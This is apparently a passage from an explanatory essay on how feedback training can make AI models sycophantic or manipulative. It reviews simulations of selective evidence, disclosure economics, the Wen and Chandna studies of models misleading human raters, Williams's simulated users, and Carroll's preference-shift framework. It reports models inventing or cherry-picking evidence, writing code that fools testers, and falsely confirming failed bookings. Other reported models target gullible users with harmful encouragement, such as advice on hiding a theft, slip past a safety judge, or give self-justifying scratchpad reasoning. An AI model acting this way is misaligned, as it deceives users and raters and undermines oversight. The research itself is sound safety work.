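The last column shows how strong a confirming reply is as evidence. A user who believes her bot is impartial multiplies the odds of her view by 1.5 for each confirming fact it reports and divides them by 1.5 for each opposing one. One confirming fact moves her confidence from 50% to 60%. To get from 50% to 99%, she needs to hear 12 more confirming facts than opposing ones.

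The factual sycophant does no damage on average while the user is undecided. She then states the false view half the time. The bot reports a fact favouring the falsehood 64% of the time when she states the false view and 16% when she states the true one, which averages to 40%, the same as an impartial bot. But if chance gives her a few misleading facts in a row, she leans toward the false view and states it more often, so the bot finds support for it more often. Once she gives the false view more than about a 71% chance, the next fact is more likely to push her further than to pull her back. An impartial bot still favours the truth 60% of the time, whatever she believes. If these conversations could go on without limit, about 15% of users with a bot that always selects would at some point reach 99% confidence in the falsehood, compared with less than 1% of users with an impartial bot.

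Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. For each setting, they simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. They then compared each rate with the very low rate for an impartial bot.

| Bot | User | Sycophantic replies needed for a significant rise in false certainty |
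|---|---|---|
| May invent facts | Assumes the bot is impartial | 10% or more |
| True facts only | Assumes the bot is impartial | 10% or more |
| May invent facts | Knows it may be sycophantic | 10% to 50% |
| True facts only | Knows it may be sycophantic | 20% or more |

When every reply was sycophantic and the bot could invent facts, half of the unsuspecting users became certain of the falsehood. The bot's reports didn't depend on what was true, so each user became convinced of whichever view she stated first. Chandra and colleagues compared this bot with one that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. The random bot misled unsuspecting users less often at every level, so invention alone doesn't explain the effect. Restricting the bot to true facts lowered the rate of false certainty, but the rate still rose as the bot became more sycophantic.

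Warning users about sycophancy helped more, reducing their rates of false certainty well below those of unsuspecting users. The informed user in the model starts by treating every level of sycophancy as equally likely, then estimates her bot's level from its replies while also trying to answer the original question. When the bot could invent facts, the rate of false certainty among informed users began to decline once 60% of replies were sycophantic, because users quickly noticed a bot that agreed with nearly everything.

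Informed users were misled more often by selected facts than by invented ones. Chandra and colleagues conjecture that this is because selection is harder to detect statistically. The figures in the first table fit this, since a bot that always selects confirms a false view 64% of the time, much closer to an impartial bot's 40% than to the 100% of a bot that always invents. Selected facts could also mislead a user who knew exactly what kind of bot she had. If it always invented, its replies would give her no evidence, so she would ignore them and stay at 50%. If it always selected, she would be right to multiply her odds by 1.31 each time she heard a confirming fact, so an unlucky run of facts could still lead her toward the false view.

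Still, the effect on informed users must be small. When a reasoner with an accurate picture of her source becomes 99% sure of something, she is wrong at most 1% of the time. An informed user can therefore become 99% sure of the falsehood in only about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she initially considered equally likely. The same limit applies to Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. If the rater demanded 99% confidence before approving, the assistant could raise its approval rate from 30% to at most 30.3%. In these models, selected evidence has a large effect only if the rater approves on weak evidence or has an inaccurate picture of her source. Chandra and colleagues accept that the two protections can reduce the harm to slightly more than the impartial bot causes, but point out that even a small increase matters for a product with a billion users.

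### Where real conversations differ from the model

In the model, the user chooses between two answers, and all the facts she hears are independent and equally strong. Real facts differ in strength. One letter from the funder settles whether the charity's grant renews, and it should outweigh any number of encouraging remarks. Such decisive facts could make selection less effective, because learning one can correct the user's belief, or more effective, because the chatbot needs to omit only one. A real user can also answer "I don't know" or consider a third explanation. She may also count the same fact five times if the chatbot words it in five different ways.

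Chandra and colleagues drew only two facts per round for convenience, which makes the restriction to true facts look more protective than it would be with a larger supply. A bot with five facts could confirm a false view 92% of the time, and one with ten could do so more than 99% of the time. An assistant that searches the web has far more than ten. With that many facts, a bot limited to the truth misleads an unsuspecting user almost as reliably as one that makes things up. An informed user is better off, because she can infer that confirming facts from such a bot are very weak evidence. *Strategic Sample Selection* describes the same trade-off in medical data. If the healthiest patients take a new treatment, good outcomes become more likely but are weaker evidence that it works.

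It is also unclear how often real assistants select evidence in this way. Chandra and colleagues cite 50–70% as a rough estimate of how often current chatbots are sycophantic. That figure comes from SycEval, which tests whether models change their answers when challenged and doesn't test for selective evidence. A model could constantly give in to challenges and still present evidence fairly when nobody objects, or the reverse.

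Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. This is plausible for people who reason badly about the same evidence, but people can also resist by ignoring the chatbot. The simulated user starts with no opinion and takes every fact seriously. Someone who firmly held the correct opinion, or who cared little about what a chatbot told her, would be harder to mislead, and the simulated rates did fall when the user started out more confident of the truth. The unsuspecting user is also not ideal in every sense, because she calculates perfectly from a false assumption about the bot.

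The model leaves out friends, newspapers and all other sources of information. Suppose a user is almost convinced of the falsehood and hears one fact from an impartial source for every fact from a bot that always selects its facts. Over 100 rounds, the bot moves her an average of 28 steps toward the falsehood (64 minus 36) and the outside source moves her 20 steps back (60 minus 40), so she still drifts toward it. Two outside facts per round would reverse the drift, assuming she gives them their full weight. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that in real conversations, chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence when confronted with it.

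### What a rater can infer from silence

Raters often see only part of what an assistant did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) call one way of exploiting this *deceptive inflation*. They define a rater's overestimation error as the amount by which the value she expects, given what she can see, exceeds the true value of what happened, or zero if it doesn't. A system shows deceptive inflation if both this error and the value the rater expects are higher on average than with the truly best system. The system doesn't have to make a false statement or intend to deceive. In their example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. If the rater takes the empty log to mean that the assistant probably never attempted the installation, hiding the failure earns a better rating than showing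 it. They prove that if the systems that score best on what raters can see aren't truly the best, those systems must show deceptive inflation or "overjustification", which means sacrificing real value to avoid looking worse than they are.

In this example, hiding the error no longer helps the assistant if the rater thinks it likely enough that an empty log conceals a failure. Economists have a general argument that she should be suspicious. Suppose a report contains between zero and three serious errors, each number is equally likely, and the assistant knows the number and can prove it. If it never disclosed the number, the director would expect 1.5 errors on average, so an assistant with a flawless report would do better by proving it. Silence would then imply one, two or three errors, an average of two, so an assistant with one error would also gain by disclosing. Silence would then imply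 an average of 2.5, so an assistant with two errors would disclose too. Only an assistant with three errors would have no reason to disclose, and the director could infer all three from its silence. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) calls this the unravelling argument and observes that its prediction of full disclosure seems overstated, since firms, defendants and politicians often keep quiet.

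The argument works only if the rater knows that the assistant has the relevant evidence. If the assistant might have nothing to show, its silence is only weak evidence of bad news. Rappoport's *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* shows that a receiver becomes more sceptical when she expects the sender to have more evidence. The director could reasonably expect the assistant to mention when the grant ends if she knew it had read the funder's letter, but she has no reason to wonder about the end date if she doesn't know the letter exists.

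A rater who is sceptical of silence also can't make up for a test that nobody ran. In the example with the 60% approval rate, the assistant ran a lenient test and reported the result, concealing nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcome stays the same if the sender may withhold results, provided that whatever it does report is verifiable and the receiver knows which test it chose. If the rater knew that the assistant could tell good work from bad and could prove it, she could reject everything that came without proof, and approval would fall back to 30%. But if the assistant never ran a test that could tell them apart, missing proof doesn't show that the work is bad. A system trained on approval could therefore gain by avoiding checks that might produce unfavourable results.

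The unravelling argument also depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as good news. *Silence is Safest* describes a case where this fails because the sender is unsure what its audience prefers. If an assistant can't tell whether the director wants the cheapest warehouse or the largest, it can't predict which details will please her, so its silence about floor space doesn't necessarily mean the warehouse is small.

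A chatbot's short answer omits nearly everything that is true about its subject, so the rater can't assume that each omission hides something unfavourable. Economists distinguish concealment, where the sender shows less than it could, from selection, where it chooses the most favourable items from a larger pool. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, compared the two in an experiment in which one participant tried to influence another with verifiable evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that selection was often the dominant distortion. Selection is also harder to notice than concealment, because a summary that gives three good reasons looks complete.

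People are often less suspicious of undisclosed information than the theory requires, even when they have reason to be suspicious. In the experiment by Farina and colleagues, some receivers did not fully account for the fact that someone had selected the evidence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simpler game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown, unless they got repeated feedback. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders had two attributes they could disclose. They expected that revealing only one would make receivers suspicious of the other, but it did not make receivers more sceptical.

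The finding about feedback is the most worrying one for training. A paid rater may judge hundreds of answers without ever learning what the answers left out, and a user may find out about the missing grant a year after clicking thumbs-up. Neither gets the repeated correction that might teach them to be suspicious when an answer doesn't mention something.

Comparing two answers side by side can expose an omission if one answer contains what the other leaves out. If the second report mentions that the funder promised only one year's money, the director can see what was missing from the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between interested parties doesn't generally bring out all the relevant information if the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. In the published version of 1986, they add that competition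 can reduce the decision maker's need for knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Two answers from the same assistant don't meet that condition, since training rewards both for the same thing. If omitting the one-year limit wins approval, both reports will come to omit it, and the director won't discover it by comparing them.

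## What do models learn when the ratings can be gamed?

Two groups tested whether models learn to exploit gameable feedback and presented their experiments at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. The first group trained models on fairly ordinary tasks and hired people to judge the results. The second built four imaginary chatbot services and simulated the users. Both reported that their models had learned to win approval they didn't deserve. A later re-examination found serious faults in the training behind the first group's results, which limit what those results can establish.

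### Raters with three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at appearing correct. They needed tasks with known answers to tell the difference.

For question answering, the researchers used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. For programming, they used APPS, a set of algorithm problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

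The starting models had about 7 billion parameters and had learned to imitate example answers. For question answering, Wen and colleagues trained them against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Passing the two easiest tests correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as raters correlated with one another (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

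Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The readers could consult the passage, and the students could run the code on their own tests. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
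|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed under any of the three rewards. The last column gives the false positive rate, which rose by as much as 24.1 points on questions and by 18.3 points on programs. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a shift toward harder problems can't explain the rise. In the first row, raters judging the trained model were wrong more often than if they had flipped a coin.

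The raters put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. The readers used the full three minutes for both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers under the two rewards and for nine of the ten students, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. But ten students is a small group, and the programming result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049).

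Wen and colleagues used the raters' comments to work out how the trained model had misled the raters. Both the starting model and the trained one invented evidence, but the starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsense, while the trained model produced plausible quotations and statistics. The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that favoured the wrong option. Such selective evidence is hard to catch even for a rater who looks up the quotation. The trained model's errors of reasoning were subtler, and its arguments were more consistent than those of the starting model, which sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

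In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's, but it fooled the raters. It used tangled nested loops and no helper functions, so the raters gave up reading it and relied on tests. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

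For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward only for right answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the other rewards, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, this reward gave no credit for a good explanation, so the explanations were often unconvincing and left raters unsure. The model therefore gained less approval than one that had learned to argue, even though it was right more often.

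They also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect misleading outputs. In earlier research, a probe had almost perfectly distinguished between the good and flawed code of a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. An improved version did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF. Nobody had trained these models to be wrong on purpose, and if a model represents its wrong program as correct, there may be no internal sign of deceit for a probe to find.

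### What the model and its judge had not read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally planned to extend this work. They ran the published code on the reading questions, using the Chatbot Arena reward model for scoring, and reproduced the central pattern in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

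They traced the problem to the information the models received. During training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of its usual length. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it classified 86–88% as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. The reward models received the question, the options and the model's argument, but none of the passage, so they couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. Because the model usually couldn't determine the right answer, it could learn almost nothing except how to persuade.

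Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and its judge. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, because the original couldn't process such long texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the judge's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Reward rose too, so the model was now earning it by giving correct answers.

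To separate the causes, they kept the new model and instructions but shortened the passages again and hid them from the judge. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the missing text mattered, but it no longer fell as reward rose. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text. But the text was missing in this run too and the pattern did not return, so the change of model or instructions must have contributed.

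Chandna and colleagues' measure also misses part of what Wen and colleagues found. It detects reward rising while accuracy falls, but Wen and colleagues found that approval rose while accuracy stayed flat. A model that kept guessing but learned to argue better would not count as gaming the reward, even though it could mislead more people. Only human raters could settle whether it did, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They also didn't re-run the other reward model for reading questions, although its judge had the same blind spot.

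They didn't re-run the programming experiment with fixes either. That experiment truncated roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code, which could explain the unreadable programs without the model having learned to game the ratings. But about two-thirds of the descriptions were complete, so the model could have learned to solve those problems. The programming result is therefore more reliable than the reading results, though it depends on ten raters and a hand-built reward.

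According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because real raters also have limited time and information. Wen also pointed out that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole passage. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in checking the arguments. The reply partly justifies using a flawed judge, since nobody reads 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes and a reward model fitted to hurried judgements will inherit their weaknesses. But it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lack the passage, since a developer who wanted correct answers would supply it.

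It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its method as a standard RLHF pipeline. Wen and colleagues had criticised earlier studies for deliberately building in misleading behaviour, and offered theirs as evidence of behaviour that emerges without anyone intending it. They neither told the model to deceive nor trained it on examples of deception. But few readers could have guessed how little information the model and its judge were given. An appendix table leaves the passage out of one reward model's inputs, but it lists the trained model's inputs the same way.

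The faults affect how the models became persuasive, but not the finding that raters approved more wrong answers even with the full passage in front of them. The reading experiments therefore support the narrower conclusion that, when neither a model nor its judge can establish the truth, training can make the model's wrong answers more convincing to people who could, in principle, check them. An assistant can be in much the same position in ordinary use. When the charity director asks about her grant, the assistant has never seen the funder's letter, and neither have the people whose ratings trained it.

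Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in real products through training on users' feedback. They also consider the risk plausible for future models. But they doubt that this experiment shows much about how often it happens when developers train on the ratings of paid annotators. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which Fluri also co-wrote, argues more broadly that many studies in this area need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

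### Four imaginary services

Williams and colleagues studied user feedback, which Chandna and colleagues regard as the greater danger. Williams's team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, over several rounds. In each round, a second language model played the users who talked with it and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The team counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then used KTO, a training method that needs only examples labelled good or bad, to make replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely.

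In the *therapy* setting, users describe a harmful habit or impulse, such as gambling, theft or violence, and want encouragement to go ahead. They give high ratings to replies that encourage them. The model learned to do this in training, sometimes adding practical advice. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was considering selling medication from her workplace to buy tickets. The model called her plan clever, described the theft as a temporary loan and told her to keep an eye on the inventory so that nobody would notice. The *politics* setting is similar, with users who reveal their opinions in their questions. The model already tended to agree with users before training, and afterward it endorsed even the most extreme views.

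In the *booking* setting, the assistant tries to reserve a flight, a table or a ticket, and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give bad ratings when they hear about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to keep asking for details as though it hadn't tried to book yet. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who drops the idea never finds out that the booking failed.

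In *Action advice*, users are undecided about trying something risky, such as smoking or skipping their medication. The simulation estimates the probability that the model's reply will make the user go ahead, then uses it to decide at random whether she does. Users who go ahead enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users took the risk far more often. Because the user's decision affects her later ratings, the model can raise them by changing that decision as well as by pleasing her.

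Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The effects of repeated rounds compound, so even a model that rarely behaved badly at the start can change quickly. As a rough illustration, suppose each round multiplies the odds of an encouraging reply by four. A reply that appeared once in 1,000 conversations would appear in about half of them after five rounds. The model can also reach a fully harmful reply gradually. A slightly warmer response to the gambler gets a slightly better rating, and the next round starts from there.

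### Harming only the users who reward it

Few people who tell a therapist about their gambling would reward the therapist for encouraging them to steal. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user, of which only the *gameable* users rewarded harmful encouragement. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might store. The notes suggested that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

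Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Some simple arithmetic explains why such a small group can matter. Let *q* be the share of gameable users, *G* the rating gained when the model gives one of them harmful encouragement, and *L* the rating lost when it gives anyone else the same reply. A model that encourages everyone changes its average rating by

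*qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*

With *q* = 0.02, this is positive only if *G* is more than 49 times *L*. A model that can tell the groups apart and encourages only the gameable users gains *qG*, which is positive no matter how small that group is or how much everyone else dislikes the behaviour. Ratings from the satisfied majority don't discourage the behaviour, because the model never behaves badly toward them.

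The arithmetic doesn't show whether training can detect such a small gain, but here it did. Williams and colleagues also report little sign that the effect faded as the gameable share shrank toward 2%.

Williams and colleagues then varied the clues, using equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users. When they removed the notes about gullibility but left clear hints in the user's message, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes. When they made the hints faint, the model struggled to tell the two kinds of user apart after one message but managed after two. In another version, users differed only in their favourite colour. Gameable users had red armbands or red football boots, and the others had blue stress balls or painted blue seascapes. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and again learned faster than it had with the notes. The researchers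 suspect that describing a user as gullible had made the safety-trained model more careful.

The colour result helps distinguish behaviour from motivation. A predator who looks for vulnerable people needs some idea of what vulnerability is, but this model only needed a feature that correlated with good ratings, and red boots worked as well as loneliness. Selective harm alone is therefore not evidence that a model has set out to find victims, although it is just as bad for the person harmed.

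When the opening messages were identical, the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation, and it often got this wrong. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. In an equal mix, about 79% of the people it harmed were gameable users, who rewarded it. If only 2% of users were gameable and the model behaved the same way, that figure would fall to about 7%. Most of its harmful replies would then earn bad ratings, so training should make it more cautious. Williams and colleagues expect this kind of dependence on the share of gameable users, so the result at 2% relies on clear clues about who is gameable. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation may well have such clues.

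The model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. Williams and colleagues note an exception for annotators who chat with the model themselves, since their messages reveal something about them.

### Safety data and an outside judge

Williams and colleagues mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training, but this made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. One likely reason is that the safety examples and the users' ratings mostly covered different situations. A model can learn to refuse dangerous requests in general and still learn to encourage a certain kind of user, with a certain kind of problem, who likes encouragement.

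They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge that could veto a conversation before the model learned from it. They tried a simple instruction to flag harmful replies, a longer list of principles, a score from 1 to 5 with a strict cut-off, and a version that turned vetoed conversations into negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best, and combining the better ones didn't help further.

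In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking at all. The judge rarely caught this, even though Williams and colleagues had shown it the hidden error and told it that concealing errors was deceptive. This outcome is arguably worse, because a traveller who was talked out of a trip may never suspect anything, while one without a ticket will discover the lie at the airport.

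In the therapy and politics settings, the judge detected most of the harmful replies, and Williams and colleagues found little harm in the conversations it let through. The model still became harmful, because it learned from borderline replies that the judge accepted and then went well beyond them. This is partly because discarding a vetoed conversation withholds the reward but doesn't penalise the reply. If the most encouraging of the permitted replies always win, each round of training pushes the model to be more encouraging, and no penalty counteracts this once its replies become harmful. Using vetoed conversations as negative examples should add that penalty, and it is not clear why this didn't work better.

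### Why the standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models a widely used test for toxic language and two sycophancy tests developed by Sharma and colleagues. One sycophancy test adds a remark such as "I think the answer is" to a quiz question and measures how much the model's accuracy changes. The other asks for feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, and checks whether the feedback becomes more positive when the user claims to like the work or to have written it.

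Scores often didn't change, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. For the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users, the difference from the original model disappeared. Models given extra safety data sometimes scored better than before training, although they still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. A developer who relied on these scores would have concluded that the extra data had worked.

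The harmful behaviour carried over from the training conversations to related situations and sometimes to quite different ones. A model trained only to give advice on risky actions learned to lie consistently about bookings. The tests missed the harmful behaviour largely because they measure other things, such as whether a model names the right capital city when a user suggests the wrong one. A model may do that and still congratulate a gambler. Targeted harm is even harder to detect because the tests don't contain the clue that triggers it. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a *backdoor*. An attacker usually plants it, but here ordinary training on ratings produced it.

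None of OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o in 2025 measured sycophancy, but these results make it doubtful that adding such a test would be enough. Inspecting conversations like the ones the model trained on, including those with unusual users, is more promising. Williams and colleagues found that a language model could identify the overt harm in the therapy and politics settings this way, but it often missed the subtler steering in the other two. Only the developer has the training conversations, so an outside evaluator who can access only the finished model may never try the combination of user and problem that reveals the behavior.

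### Reasons that follow the reward

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied, in a scratchpad the user couldn't see. They had trained it without written reasoning, on the therapy setting with 10% gameable users. They then gave it two versions of the same user that differed only in character traits.

The model's scratchpad reasoning differed along with its replies. For gameable users, the reasoning nearly always supported the harmful reply, and nearly always on the grounds that it was good for the user. The model sometimes misread what the user had written to reach that conclusion. It often described deceiving or manipulating the user as being for their benefit, and in rare cases it stated a harmful aim without that justification. It almost never reasoned its way to a safer reply, for instance by recognizing that drug abuse is dangerous.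 When Williams and colleagues asked the model to justify its replies afterwards, it reliably presented them as harmless.

They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding arguments for a conclusion one already favours. They speculate that the model had absorbed the justifications it learned to give users and then repeated them in its private scratchpad. A simpler possible explanation is that training had fixed the replies before anyone asked for reasons, so a model that writes text consistent with its next reply will produce reasons that fit. Either way, someone checking the scratchpads for ill intent would mostly have found concern for the user's wellbeing.

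The scratchpads don't establish what the model was trying to achieve. If they accurately described its reasoning, its willingness to deceive would be evidence of strategic manipulation, while its constant concern for the user would be evidence that it wasn't aiming for approval. But other researchers have found that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusions. They also based their account on reading examples and didn't count how often each pattern occurred.

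### How realistic were the ratings?

The simulated ratings are the weakest part of the experiments by Williams and colleagues. In three of the four settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the users who rated another copy of itself. A reply to a gullible smoker therefore earned a high rating if this small model, playing the smoker, approved of it. Real smokers might find the same reply absurd. The trained model could also have learned to exploit quirks of the simulation that no human shares.

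The settings also made harm more likely. The booking system failed every time, and every user who took a risk enjoyed it. The booking error message even included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error, which may have made it easier for the model to learn to talk users out of their plans. Williams and colleagues acknowledge much of this artificiality and say they wanted to show that manipulation *can* emerge, not to estimate how often it does.

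Their main defence of the simulation is the result at 2%. If a model can find and exploit a tiny minority, the simulation only needs to describe a few users. They suggest that some people might reward harmful replies because people like validation, rate a reply before they feel its consequences, and can't see everything the assistant does. They also say some may deliberately reward bad behaviour to teach it to the model. The defence is reasonable for therapy-like conversations. It is hardly needed in the booking setting, since almost anyone would rate a confirmed booking above a failed one if they couldn't tell that the confirmation was false.

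Running the same experiment on real people would mean encouraging addicts and measuring how much they liked it, which no ethics board would approve. Williams and colleagues cited a study by Wen and colleagues, published at around the same time, as evidence that real people respond in the same way. That evidence is now weaker, and Carroll, joint first author of the work with simulated users, helped to show why. The GPT-4o update involved ratings from real users, but OpenAI published no comparison that isolates the effect of those ratings.

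The results may also not hold for larger and newer models, since the main experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues repeated their training on three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased in all of them. A larger and newer model could game ratings less because it can solve more problems honestly, and the re-run with full passages suggests that training will favour honest work when the model can do it and the judge can recognise it. But such a model can also infer more about a user from fewer clues, and better honest work wouldn't help in a setting like therapy, where the gameable user rewards the harmful reply however capable the model is.

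Nearly all of these models trained on conversations of only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase noticeably. They expect better methods to change that. They describe their results as "gaming" rather than "tampering" because they think the models exploited weaknesses that users already had, without lastingly changing what users valued. A model trained over months of contact with the same person might also learn to create weaknesses that it could then exploit.

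## When does it pay a system to change what people want?

The simulated gamblers already wanted encouragement. A system that deals with the same person for months could also win approval through a *preference shift*, a change in what the person wants rather than what she believes. Some wants are easier to satisfy than others, so a system rewarded for future satisfaction earns more reward by moving people toward the easier ones.

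A system has the strongest incentive to change people when honest work satisfies them least. In the warehouse example, an assistant that can't fix the budget, and admits it, gets 4 marks per report from the strict charity director and would get 9 if she learned to care less. Suppose it loses 20 marks in all while it gradually lowers her standards. It then makes up that loss in four reports and gains 5 marks on every report after that. An assistant that can fix the budget gets 10 whether or not her standards change, so it gains nothing by changing them.

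Carroll and colleagues describe a milder case based on Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. They imagine a person who plays with a robot and comes to enjoy whichever job she does. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so she has three enjoyable moments per soup if she likes delivering onions and one if she likes carrying plates. A robot rewarded for her enjoyment could block her way to the plates until she switches to onions and learns to like them.

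### A reward function that can change

Carroll and colleagues build their changing reward functions into a Markov decision process, the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning. The result, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- *S* is the set of states the world can be in, and *s* is one of them.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in, and *θ* is one of them.
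- *A* is the set of actions open to the system, and *a* is one of them.
- *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*) is the probability that the world moves to *s*′ and the person to *θ*′ after the system takes action *a*.
- *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that a person in cognitive state *θ* gives to the step in which action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s*′.

A person's reward function also covers steps that happen while she is in a different cognitive state. Someone who is sober can have firm views about what a friend should do if she asks for the car keys when drunk. The same step can therefore have several scores, and a designer has to choose which ones to add up. Three of the choices are

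wants at each step: *R*_θ₀(step 0) + *R*_θ₁(step 1) + … + *R*_θ(H−1)(step *H* − 1)

initial wants: *R*_θ₀(step 0) + *R*_θ₀(step 1) + … + *R*_θ₀(step *H* − 1)

final wants: *R*_θH(step 0) + *R*_θH(step 1) + … + *R*_θH(step *H* − 1)

where *H* is the horizon, *θ*₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start and *θ*_H is her state at the end.

Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already make these choices without meaning to. A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks optimises for what the user wants at each step, because each click reflects her wants at that moment. A developer who fits a reward model to a person's present judgements, then trains an assistant against it over long simulated conversations, optimises for what that person wanted at the start. If each word of an answer counts as a step, ordinary RLHF comes closest to optimising for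 what the rater wants at the end, because she judges the answer after reading it, when it has already affected her.

These matches are approximate and depend on assumptions, such as that the system's observations reveal the person's cognitive state. Without such assumptions, the learned reward mixes the preferences of different people in different moods. Carroll and colleagues see no reason to expect this mixture to strike the right balance by accident.

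### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. The two Bobs score the system's actions like this:

| | Show conspiracies | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob | 100 | −100 |

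In his natural state, Bob never wants to see the material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but once he becomes one, he always wants to see it, even if he were to lose interest.

If the system optimises for what Bob wants at each step, the first exposure lowers its total by 100, because natural Bob scores that exposure. Every later exposure adds 100. The totals below start from natural Bob and compare a system that always leaves him alone with one that always shows him conspiracies.

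| Steps | Wants at each step: leave alone / show | Initial wants: leave alone / show | Final wants: leave alone / show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / −100 | 10 / −100 | 10 / 100 |
| 2 | 20 / 0 | 20 / −200 | 20 / 200 |
| 3 | 30 / 100 | 30 / −300 | 30 / 300 |
| 10 | 100 / 800 | 100 / −1,000 | 100 / 1,000 |

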